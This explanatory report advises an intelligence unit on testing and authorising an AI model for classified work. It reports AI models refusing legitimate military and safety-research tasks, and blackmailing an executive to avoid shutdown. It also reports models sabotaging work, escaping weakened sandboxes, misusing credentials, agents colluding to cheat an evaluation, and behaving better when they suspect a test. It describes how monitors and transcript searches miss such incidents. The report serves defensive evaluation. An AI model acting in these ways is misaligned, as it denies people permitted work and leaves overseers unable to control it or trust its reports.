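*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every question five times with the options shuffled, which produced about 380,000 answers.

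A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed on only 43% of questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's Gemini. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers and used it in under 2%. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

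The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may reflect sound strategy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller battlefield kind, in 95% of the games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won, but in games with one it escalated sharply and won 75%. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

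Payne's 95% and Jensen and colleagues' 2% differ partly because the first is a share of games and the second a share of decisions. An average game in Payne's study involved about 31 decisions by the two sides together. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision, nearly half of such games would include it. Payne's games also had winners and losers, which gave the models a reason to escalate, and the two studies mostly used different models.

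Neither study gave people the same scenarios, so neither shows that models are more warlike than officers. An earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts. All of these crises were artificial, and a multiple-choice question leaves out options such as calling an ally or asking for more information.

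The instability is better established than any model's tendency to escalate, and it bears more directly on the unit's work. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear crisis and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If the unit wants advice from Model A, it should treat advising as a new task and ask each test question several times, with and without a deadline, in every language its analysts use. A commander who sees only one confident answer can't tell whether another run would have recommended something else.

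### When the model declines the work

Intelligence reports describe bombs, torture and assassination plots, and suppliers train their models to avoid helping with such things. For this unit, a refusal is a reliability failure, and it can be hard to notice because a model that declines to handle one report out of forty may simply leave it out.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline legitimate military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". If they found one, a second model classified the answer as a refusal, a vague deflection, a lack of knowledge or a full answer. The researchers counted blank answers separately.

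DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of the questions, the most of any general-purpose model. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39% and GPT-5.2 only 4%. The models would probably refuse far less often in an ordinary day's work, because the veterans chose questions likely to be refused. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary ones fall short. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked mostly older models about the law of war and rules of engagement, and none refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The few refusals clustered in high-stakes cases, such as the handling of detainees.

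The unit can't learn from either rate how Model A would handle its reports. Its own test should include past mornings with violent material and sort failures into the same categories, because they need different fixes. Blank answers probably come from a filter outside the model, which the supplier can change without changing the model's weights. A refusal by the model itself may need new instructions. In the study that compared languages, several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine responded when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. If new instructions can't fix the refusals, the unit needs a different version of the model.

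If the unit uses another model to grade answers, analysts should check a sample of the grades. When FitzGerald and colleagues relied only on a second model for grading, the violent content triggered that model's safety training, and it marked many full answers as refusals.

Further training for government users can change a model's knowledge and its refusals separately. *SALUTE* (2026) presents a small defence-tuned model that beat the general models it was built from on all eight tasks of its developers' own benchmark. But EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter military model answered only 3% of the veterans' questions, the same as the OpenAI model it was built on, so its military training had not reduced its refusals.

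FitzGerald and colleagues then altered that model's weights to suppress refusals, at several strengths.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tests | Change on a test of common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3% | None | None |
| Moderate change | 70% | Down 2% | Down 13% |
| Strong change | 93% | Down 14% | Down 17% |

The last column should worry an intelligence unit most, because a model that repeats common falsehoods more often is a poor choice for summarising uncertain reports. The moderate change also cut refusals of harmful requests with no military content from about 95% to 57%, weakening protections that the unit might want to keep. Another set of questions included many that were unanswerable because they used invented terms or did not specify which ship. The altered model answered 76% of that set and almost never declined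 for lack of information, so it probably made some answers up.

FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training military models without the safety data that causes these refusals, while keeping other safeguards. They tested public models and EdgeRunner's own, but not the government versions that large suppliers offer. If Model A's maker offers a version that refuses less often, the unit should rerun its whole test on it, including the questions it ought to refuse.

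### How far the official guidance fits

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI, which check whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". The manual explicitly excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, so an official can't cite it as a standard that Model A has met. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI mature.

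Several of its rules are still worth adopting. Testers must keep a set of test cases that shares nothing with the development data, and must not show it to the developers. The set should include faulty inputs and unfamiliar situations, and should grow over time. Testers must also examine the model within the whole system, together with its users, and consider the consequences of its errors.

Other rules are written for projects that build their own model. They have the developers document the training data and retrain the model until it reaches the required performance, but the unit can't make Model A's supplier do either. The manual's example measures, such as accuracy and precision, work best when each case has one right answer, but ten analysts could write ten different summaries of the same morning, all of them good.

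The armed services can't easily reuse each other's test results either. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, explains that each service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and thresholds, and that the Navy doesn't have to accept, or even read, the Air Force's evidence on a similar system. Courtney also describes a January 2026 memorandum in which the defence secretary told the department to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, but authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months. A unit that already has test cases from past mornings, answer lists and grading rules could test a new version in days, but one that starts from nothing will miss the 30-day target or skip the test.

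Help from central offices may come slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by Congress's watchdog, found that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has workforce and collaboration problems in its work on responsible AI. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department and the Director of National Intelligence's office have also asked companies for a shared evaluation harness, software that connects to a model, runs tests and measures the results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the harness should support tests with people, agents and attackers. It could make the unit's test easier to repeat elsewhere, but the unit would still have to decide what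 counts as a good summary.

### Secret test cases

The test uses Secret reports from past mornings, so it is Secret too. One advantage is that no supplier can train a model on the answers. Public benchmarks need special arrangements to get the same protection. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that will grade models on "exclusive data", as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

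Secrecy also keeps the cases from the people who could fix the model. If version 3 drops caveats from one type of intercepted call, the unit may be able to tell the supplier only that it "drops caveats", and the supplier may fix a different problem. The unit could write a similar unclassified case, with the same structure but an invented country, and confirm that the model fails on that too. An official with the right authority would have to review the new case before it left the network. Or the supplier's cleared staff could look at the real case.

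There is some evidence that twins can work. FitzGerald and colleagues had models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and models' results on the two sets correlated above 0.9. Most correlations were weaker, at 0.6 or more, with a less realistic set that a model wrote from a list of topics. But absolute rates differed even between the veterans' questions and the variations. GPT-5.2 answered 4% of the former and 16% of the latter. The unit could use twins to choose between models, and should use the real reports to estimate how often the chosen model will fail.

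The same caution applies to public benchmarks. A model that summarises news well may stumble on the source codes and cautious phrasing of intelligence reports. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested nine models on military decisions, found that they made much worse tactical choices under the constraints of real deployment. Even a benchmark on the right subject may therefore overstate a model's reliability if the test conditions were easier than those on the Secret network.

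If the unit keeps its test secret and reports that Model A scored 98%, outsiders can't tell how hard the mornings were or how strictly they were graded. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their military test sets private, but let any US service member or civil servant ask to audit the data and methods. The unit could offer the same to cleared testers from another agency. The testers should pick which mornings they regrade, since the unit could pick easy ones. The unit could also publish the number of cases, the types of error and the human baseline without revealing anything from the reports.

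## Testing whether the model might misuse its access

The tests for leaks and errors mostly assume that Model A tries to do its job and sometimes fails. It could also use its access for things nobody asked it to do. A model that only writes a morning summary has few chances to do this. If the unit adds the tools it has been considering, Model A will be able to fetch reports from other offices and email the result. The same permissions might let it copy files it doesn't need or delete the record of what it did. AI agents have done similar things in experiments and, during 2026, on real networks.

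### The argument for treating a model as an insider

Security officials call a person with authorised access an insider, and they run programmes to spot insiders who might do harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat AI models as insiders too. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, so they have an interest in recommending more such tests.

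The first premise is that models have access to sensitive data and systems. Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with data at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the defence department has agreements to put models on networks at IL6 and above, and the NSA reportedly uses a restricted model to scan for weaknesses. Authorised access can include a "special understanding" of an organisation, and a model that scans a network has information about its weaknesses. The premise is well supported, but whether it holds for a particular model depends on how that model is deployed. Under the unit's first plan, Model A can read about forty reports a day and write one document, which is much less access than an analyst has.

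The next premise is that models can do harm with their access. The official definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so the argument doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions. In experiments, models have passed information to outsiders without telling their users, threatened blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that behaves this way in a contrived test may not do so in an office. The experiments are much better evidence of what models can do than of how often they will do it.

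This premise is easy to satisfy if mistakes also count, because a backup program that copies files to the wrong drive would then be an insider. A model differs from the backup program because it can work out steps that no programmer wrote, and because some models have tried to conceal such steps.

The last premise is that insider-risk programmes cover only people. Most of the American definitions refer to a "person" or to "personnel", though Pistillo and colleagues note that a few don't. They call this a coverage gap, and it is a real one, but some other government rules do cover software. An authorising official still has to accept the risk of each system, and according to the former official who spoke to Nextgov, before staff receive a model the NSA looks for ways it might get out of its environment.

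Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That conclusion is too strong, because their premises show only that models and people could cause the same kinds of harm. They don't show that the causes are alike or that measures designed for people would work on a model.

### Which parts of vetting carry over

The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every few years, and now checks records about them continuously. Continuous evaluation also suits AI models, and the reasons for it are stronger, because a supplier can replace a model's weights overnight, while an analyst's character rarely changes that fast.

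Some of the grounds for disqualifying people, such as mishandling protected information or misusing computer systems, also apply to models with little rewriting. Others, such as debts and heavy drinking, have no equivalent. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to define in advance which behaviours would lead a model to lose its access, and to set procedures for containing the model, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. For Model A, the unit could list sending data to an address outside its permitted list, switching off a log, and giving a false account of its own actions. The unit should write this list before the tests begin, because a team that wants a new tool will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

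An investigator vetting a person relies heavily on life history, but a model may have a much shorter one. Former employers and neighbours can describe how an applicant behaved years before she thought of applying. Version 3 of Model A may be only three months old, and version 2's record comes from a model with different weights. But the supplier may have records of millions of version 3's sessions, far more than any investigator has on a person.

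Deterrence also mostly fails, because a model can't lose its career or go to prison, as an officer who leaks a report can. Nobody has shown that threatening to withdraw a model makes it more trustworthy.

The largest difference between clearing a person and clearing a model is the number of copies. If the government clears a model by mistake, every office that uses it has the same problem, whereas a mistake about one analyst is limited to that analyst. The problem could appear in every office at the same time, because a report that sets off bad behaviour in one copy will probably do so in the others. Copies also help testers, who can do two things that are impossible with a person: put the same model into the same situation 10,000 times, and withdraw every copy at once if they don't like the results.

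*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, takes a similar middle position. It suggests that methods developed for human insiders may be useful for AI, despite "profound differences" in what drives each. It calls for more research on the origins of insider risk in both humans and AI, and advises extreme caution before deploying fully autonomous systems.

### The case for confining the model instead

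Many security engineers would reject the comparison with employees. They see a model as software, and they think the right response to untrusted software is to limit what it can reach. The official can do this without judging the model's character, by assuming that it will misuse any permission it has, working out the worst result, and removing permissions until that result is tolerable.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety argument for an invented company called RobotCorp. The argument assumes that the company's AI is misaligned, and relies on monitoring and controls to detect harmful actions, or on the company's ability to recover from them. The researchers compared this with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and concluded that AI and human insiders both need oversight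 and control. They also questioned the assumption of misalignment, since some of the dangers may never arise if an AI agent has no motive to cause them.

Confinement doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, so it works even if the model behaved well only during testing.

Confinement, like the host's controls, can't stop Model A from slanting a summary of reports it has to read. It also depends on engineers finding every gap before the model does, and several of the 2026 incidents began with a gap nobody had noticed.

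In practice the two camps recommend many of the same measures. Pistillo and colleagues also ask for controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring. The camps mainly disagree about good test results, which are a reason to expand access if a model is like an employee but justify very little extra access if it is software to be confined. For Secret reports, the confinement view is the safer starting point, and the unit can use tests to look for reasons to restrict Model A further.

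### From simulated blackmail to weakened sandboxes

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the experiment that made this subject widely known, gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. The experiment did show that models from competing companies would take a harmful step that nobody had suggested to them. All the models tested are now well out of date.

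Newer tests use less dramatic situations. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic now tests its models in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on the tests for the November release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

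*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes more fully how Anthropic tests for this. The model gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait may be a file, a password or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may add urgency or tell the model to search widely, but they never tell or permit it to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first to prevent real harm.

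Siren distinguishes between reaching outside or trying to, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. Mythos 5 used what was there without a reasonable justification in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%, but these newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Combining these rates with the 3.1% and 39% from the release tests would be misleading because they count different things.

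The unit should count every attempt a model makes to go beyond its authorized access. A developer may reasonably forgive a model that looks where access was left open and does nothing further. On a Secret network, however, looking may itself be a violation, because a model that opens another compartment's folder has already read the file names. By this count, the newest models still make such attempts often.

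Anthropic also found that models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the instructions described it, set out its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. Adding a tool for reporting security holes and an automatic check on each command reduced unjustified use to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the rates in these scenarios aren't probabilities for real use, and that none of these measures replaces repairing the sandbox. Because the instructions had such a large effect, the unit should test Model A with the exact instructions it will have at work.

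The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for a different kind of misuse, the sabotage of safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with safety research. In later tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning in its outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either, so neighbouring versions from one supplier can behave differently.

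### What agents did outside the simulations

Mythos 5 caused trouble in testing despite a fairly good assessment. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of nearly all its earlier models, but warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In August AISI reported that this had happened in its own tests. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

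AISI responded mainly by strengthening confinement. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. If a specialist institute needed these changes, an intelligence unit should assume that its own test environment has gaps too.

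The largest incident of the year also began in a test, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The details are less certain than the overall account, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

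Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. In a smaller case, AISI misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The unit could test for this by asking Model A to summarize a set of reports when half of them are locked, leaving the password for the locked folder where the model can find it, and seeing whether it reports the problem or uses the password.

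Cheating can also spread between agents. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours of its first message. Wijk and colleagues found that dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks then worked together on cheats that would help them all. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board, so the incident doesn't show how often an otherwise honest agent would follow a bad example.

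A test of a single copy can't show how several copies will behave together. Suppose one copy of Model A drafts the morning summary and a second copy checks it against the reports. If the first copy skips ten reports and claims to have read them all, the second may start skipping reports too. The unit should test the two copies together and, in some runs, instruct the first to cheat. A checker from another supplier may be less likely to imitate the first model, but the unit would have to test that pair too.

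### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Models can infer this from many clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left somewhere too convenient. If a model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test results are misleading. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system able to both deceive and recognise a test might appear harmless during evaluation and act differently in use.

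Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment gave an early sign of how much a model's behavior can change when it believes it is being tested. In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers didn't assign these conclusions, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

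AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same figure. Mythos 5.2 is also the model with the 3.1% result in the weakened sandbox. It voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and according to Pogorelec's account of the release, Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect both better behaviour and better detection of tests, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

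The unit could lose much of its evidence if the model recognises scenarios as tests. Suppose the unit runs 300 scenarios and Model A behaves well in all of them. If the model would behave the same way at work, a true misuse rate of 1% would produce this result only about one time in twenty. Now suppose that Model A recognises 96% of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 12 scenarios provide evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing. Even if it misused its access 22% of the time in such scenarios, it would still produce 12 clean results in a row about one time in twenty.

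In the worst case, the model behaves well only because it has concluded that it is in a test. But a model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it may act the same way whatever it concludes. The unit can't tell from the clean results alone which case applies.

A capable model could also pass a test without recognising that it was being tested. After finding no sabotage in three Claude models, AISI pointed out that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success. Such a model would then pass any test in which it had little chance of getting away with sabotage.

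### Realistic tests, records of use and internal activity

The most direct remedy is to make the tests look like ordinary work. The unit can do this with a copy of its own network, real reports from past mornings and the same instructions Model A will have later. Testers can check how well this works by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and by comparing its behaviour in runs with and without such a mention. They shouldn't have Model A help write or repair its own tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, notes that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to work on the infrastructure used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to tamper with it.

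More realistic tests deserve only moderate trust, because a model may still recognize them as tests. A test for misuse needs some temptation, such as a password to another compartment's files, and that rarely turns up in ordinary work. Testers can hide the temptation better, but a more capable model may also get better at noticing it.

Evidence from real use avoids the problem of staging. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own. The monitoring found no long-running deception. This is better evidence about routine work than any simulation, though at that rate a million completions could still include up to 100 such actions. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to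 "low" after the year's incidents.

Records of use also reveal behaviour that short tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. The think tank concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control.

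A search of the records can miss incidents. After its models got into real systems during outside cyber tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged and found nothing else as serious. A supplier that reports no incidents should therefore explain what it searched and how. The unit should also ask whether the records include work like its own, since a good record at writing software is weak evidence of how a model will behave when working with Secret reports.

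Monitoring may be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. How the unit should monitor Model A once it is in use belongs in the conditions of its approval.

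The third remedy is to look inside the model. Researchers can read a model's internal signals as it works and link some patterns in them to ideas, such as the idea that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such readings showed Mythos Preview suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. Researchers can also weaken these signals and see whether the model then behaves worse, which tests more directly whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

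Apollo Research argues that outside testers need this kind of access, which suppliers of closed models rarely give. For now, internal readings are more useful for casting doubt on a clean result than for confirming it. If they show that Model A treats the unit's scenarios as tests, the official has good reason to discount a clean result. If they show nothing, the researchers may have been looking for the wrong pattern. The unit could ask the supplier to do this work on version 3 and share the results, but the supplier would then be checking its own product.

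A careful supplier combines all these kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little expected harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the damage. Each claim partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation because it may be more common than the company believes. The unit should ask for a similar argument about Model A, but much of Anthropic's argument is about how it uses its models internally, and it wouldn't answer the unit's question about forty Secret reports and an email tool.

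### What the results can justify

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. If Model A finds a password to the HARBOUR files and uses it after clear instructions to stay out, the official knows that this version will sometimes do so. Whether the model suspected a test hardly matters, because a model that breaks the rules even when it thinks it is being watched is no safer unobserved.

Testers should still look at what caused a failure. In some scenarios the instructions are vague enough that a sensible new employee might also have used the password. Running the scenario again with clear instructions will show whether the wording was the main cause.

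| Result for version 3 | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| It misuses access despite clear instructions | Refusing the tools, and delaying other uses until the supplier explains the failure |
| It reaches outside only when the instructions set no limits | Allowing only deployments with clear instructions, after engineers close the gap |
| It behaves well but often mentions that it may be in a test | No extra access on the strength of these tests |
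| It behaves well, rarely mentions a test, and records of real use agree | Modest support for access that the unit's controls already make tolerable |

Even the last result covers only the situations the testers thought of, and it can't rule out a planted backdoor that responds to a phrase they never tried. That risk is probably acceptable for the original morning summary. Model A has no tools there, sees only reports its readers are allowed to see, and can do little worse than write a bad summary, which the unit has other ways to catch.

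The unit could limit the email tool by having software restrict it to a fixed list of addresses, attach only the finished summary and keep a log that Model A can't edit. A misaligned model could then still send its usual readers a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the reports to anyone else. Without these limits, the official should refuse the tool, even if Model A behaved perfectly in all 300 scenarios.

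## Setting the tiers and deciding

The authorising official now has a thick file on version 3 of Model A and must decide which uses it justifies. A single verdict on the model isn't enough, because results that are good enough for drafting letters may be far too weak for an agent with an email account. Tiers set in advance how much evidence each kind of request needs. The scheme below is an unofficial illustration for this unit. The Department of Defense has until June 2027 to finish its own levels of assessment.

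### Three scales and four tiers

The official scores each request on three scales and adds up the points.

| Points | Sensitivity of the data | Power to act | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public | Answers from what the user gives it | Somebody redoes the work |
| 1 | CUI | Reads and searches for itself | The office loses time or money that it can recover |
| 2 | Secret | Writes: changes records or sends messages once a person approves | A serious setback to an operation, or injury to a person |
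| 3 | Top Secret, or any compartment | (not used) | Deaths, or a loss that nobody can undo |
| 4 | (not used) | Acts unsupervised | (not used) |

A total of 0 to 2 puts the request in Tier 1, 3 or 4 in Tier 2, 5 to 7 in Tier 3, and 8 to 10 in Tier 4. Acting unsupervised scores 4 points instead of 3 because it removes the person who might have caught a mistake. A request that scores 3 for harm goes into at least Tier 3, whatever its total, so that low scores for public data and a lack of tools can't put a life-threatening request in a lower tier.

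The official should score power by what the tools permit, regardless of what users say they intend, and score harm by the worst error that could plausibly get through.

Adding the points treats unlike things as comparable. There is no objective basis for equating the step from Secret to Top Secret with the step from a delay to an injury, and another official could reasonably choose different weights. If a request falls near a boundary, it is worth checking whether a second set of weights changes the tier.

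### Where the data level gives the wrong answer

Suppose analysts want an assistant that finds documents in their Top Secret files. It can open only what its user may read, it can't send anything, and the analyst reads the original document before using it. The assistant scores 3 for data, 1 for power and 1 for harm, for a total of 5, which puts it in Tier 3. Now suppose a supply office wants an agent to run an unclassified logistics system, placing and changing fuel orders without approval. The agent scores 1 for data, 4 for power and 3 for harm, for a total of 8, which puts it in Tier 4.

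The agent's ordinary mistakes are more dangerous than the assistant's, although an official who looked only at the data would treat the assistant far more strictly. If the agent records an order for 20,000 gallons as 20,000 litres, no secret leaks, but a convoy gets about a quarter of the fuel it needs, and perhaps nobody notices until the trucks stop. When the assistant makes a comparable mistake, an analyst opens the wrong document and sees that it is wrong.

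The assistant is safer only because of its limits. If it had an email tool, or if its search ignored compartments, it could leak information that would do more harm than any fuel order. The choice of weights also affects whether the two systems fall in different tiers, more than it affects which one scores higher. If acting unsupervised scored 3, the agent's total would be 7 and it would share Tier 3 with the assistant, though still with more points.

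The data level determines where a model may run. A Top Secret file needs a Top Secret host even for a spelling check, and a low total never relaxes this requirement.

### The minimum evidence for each tier

Each tier adds to the requirements of the tiers before it.

| Evidence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A current ATO on a network authorised for the data | Logs of what the model read and wrote | Fingerprints that match the tested weights | A tested way to stop the model and undo its actions |
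| Supplier | A lawful purchase and a contract that covers the task | A signed statement of where the weights came from and who can change them | Control over updates, and whatever training records the supplier will show | A full account of known incidents, and a replacement that staff have tried |
| Confidentiality | Terms that bar the supplier from training on the data | An access filter that engineers have inspected | No leaks from 300 planted records | Hidden-instruction tests of every tool |
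| Reliability | 50 sample tasks that staff have checked | 300 sample tasks, with errors weighted by severity | Repeated runs, and a comparison with people doing the same work | An error limit based on the number of actions in a year |
| Conduct | The supplier's published results | The supplier's results for a similar deployment | Misuse tests on a copy of the network, with the real instructions and tools | Tests by somebody who neither sells the model nor asked for it, and limits that hold even if the model misbehaves |

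Tier 1 has few conduct requirements because a model without tools, whose user reads every line of its output, has little access to misuse. Some requirements won't fit every request. A chatbot that plans flood evacuations from public maps belongs in Tier 3 because of the danger to life, but it has no secrets to leak. In that case, the official can skip the planted records and write down why.

### What a clean run of tests can show

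The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails at a true rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The official wants the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, and statisticians usually draw that line where the clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

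The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of the rate, since a perfect model and a slightly faulty one would get the same bound if both passed the same number of tests without a failure.

The bound's practical implications depend heavily on scale. Suppose a platform the size of GenAI.mil, which has 1.7 million users, handles 2 million prompts a day, little more than one per user.

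| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 120,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 |

The unit produces about 250 summaries a year, one per working day, so a 1% bound allows two or three bad ones a year. The same 300 trials could be enough to justify approving the summary but far too few to justify approving the platform.

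The lower rows take a lot of labor because the answers have to be checked. If a person needs one minute per answer, checking 300,000 trials takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, and checking six million takes about fifty. A second model can grade faster, but it will miss some failures, and the testers have to check a sample by hand to learn how many. If it misses one in ten, the bound rises from 3 ÷ *n* to about 3.3 ÷ *n*.

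A test with a failure is still useful. With one failure the bound is about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and with two it is about 6.3 ÷ *n*. One failure in 300 trials therefore gives a bound of about 1.6%, and the unit would need about 475 trials with only one failure to claim 1%. The testers should fix the number of trials before they start, because the calculation doesn't hold if they keep going until they get 300 clean trials in a row.

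### When the trials are not independent

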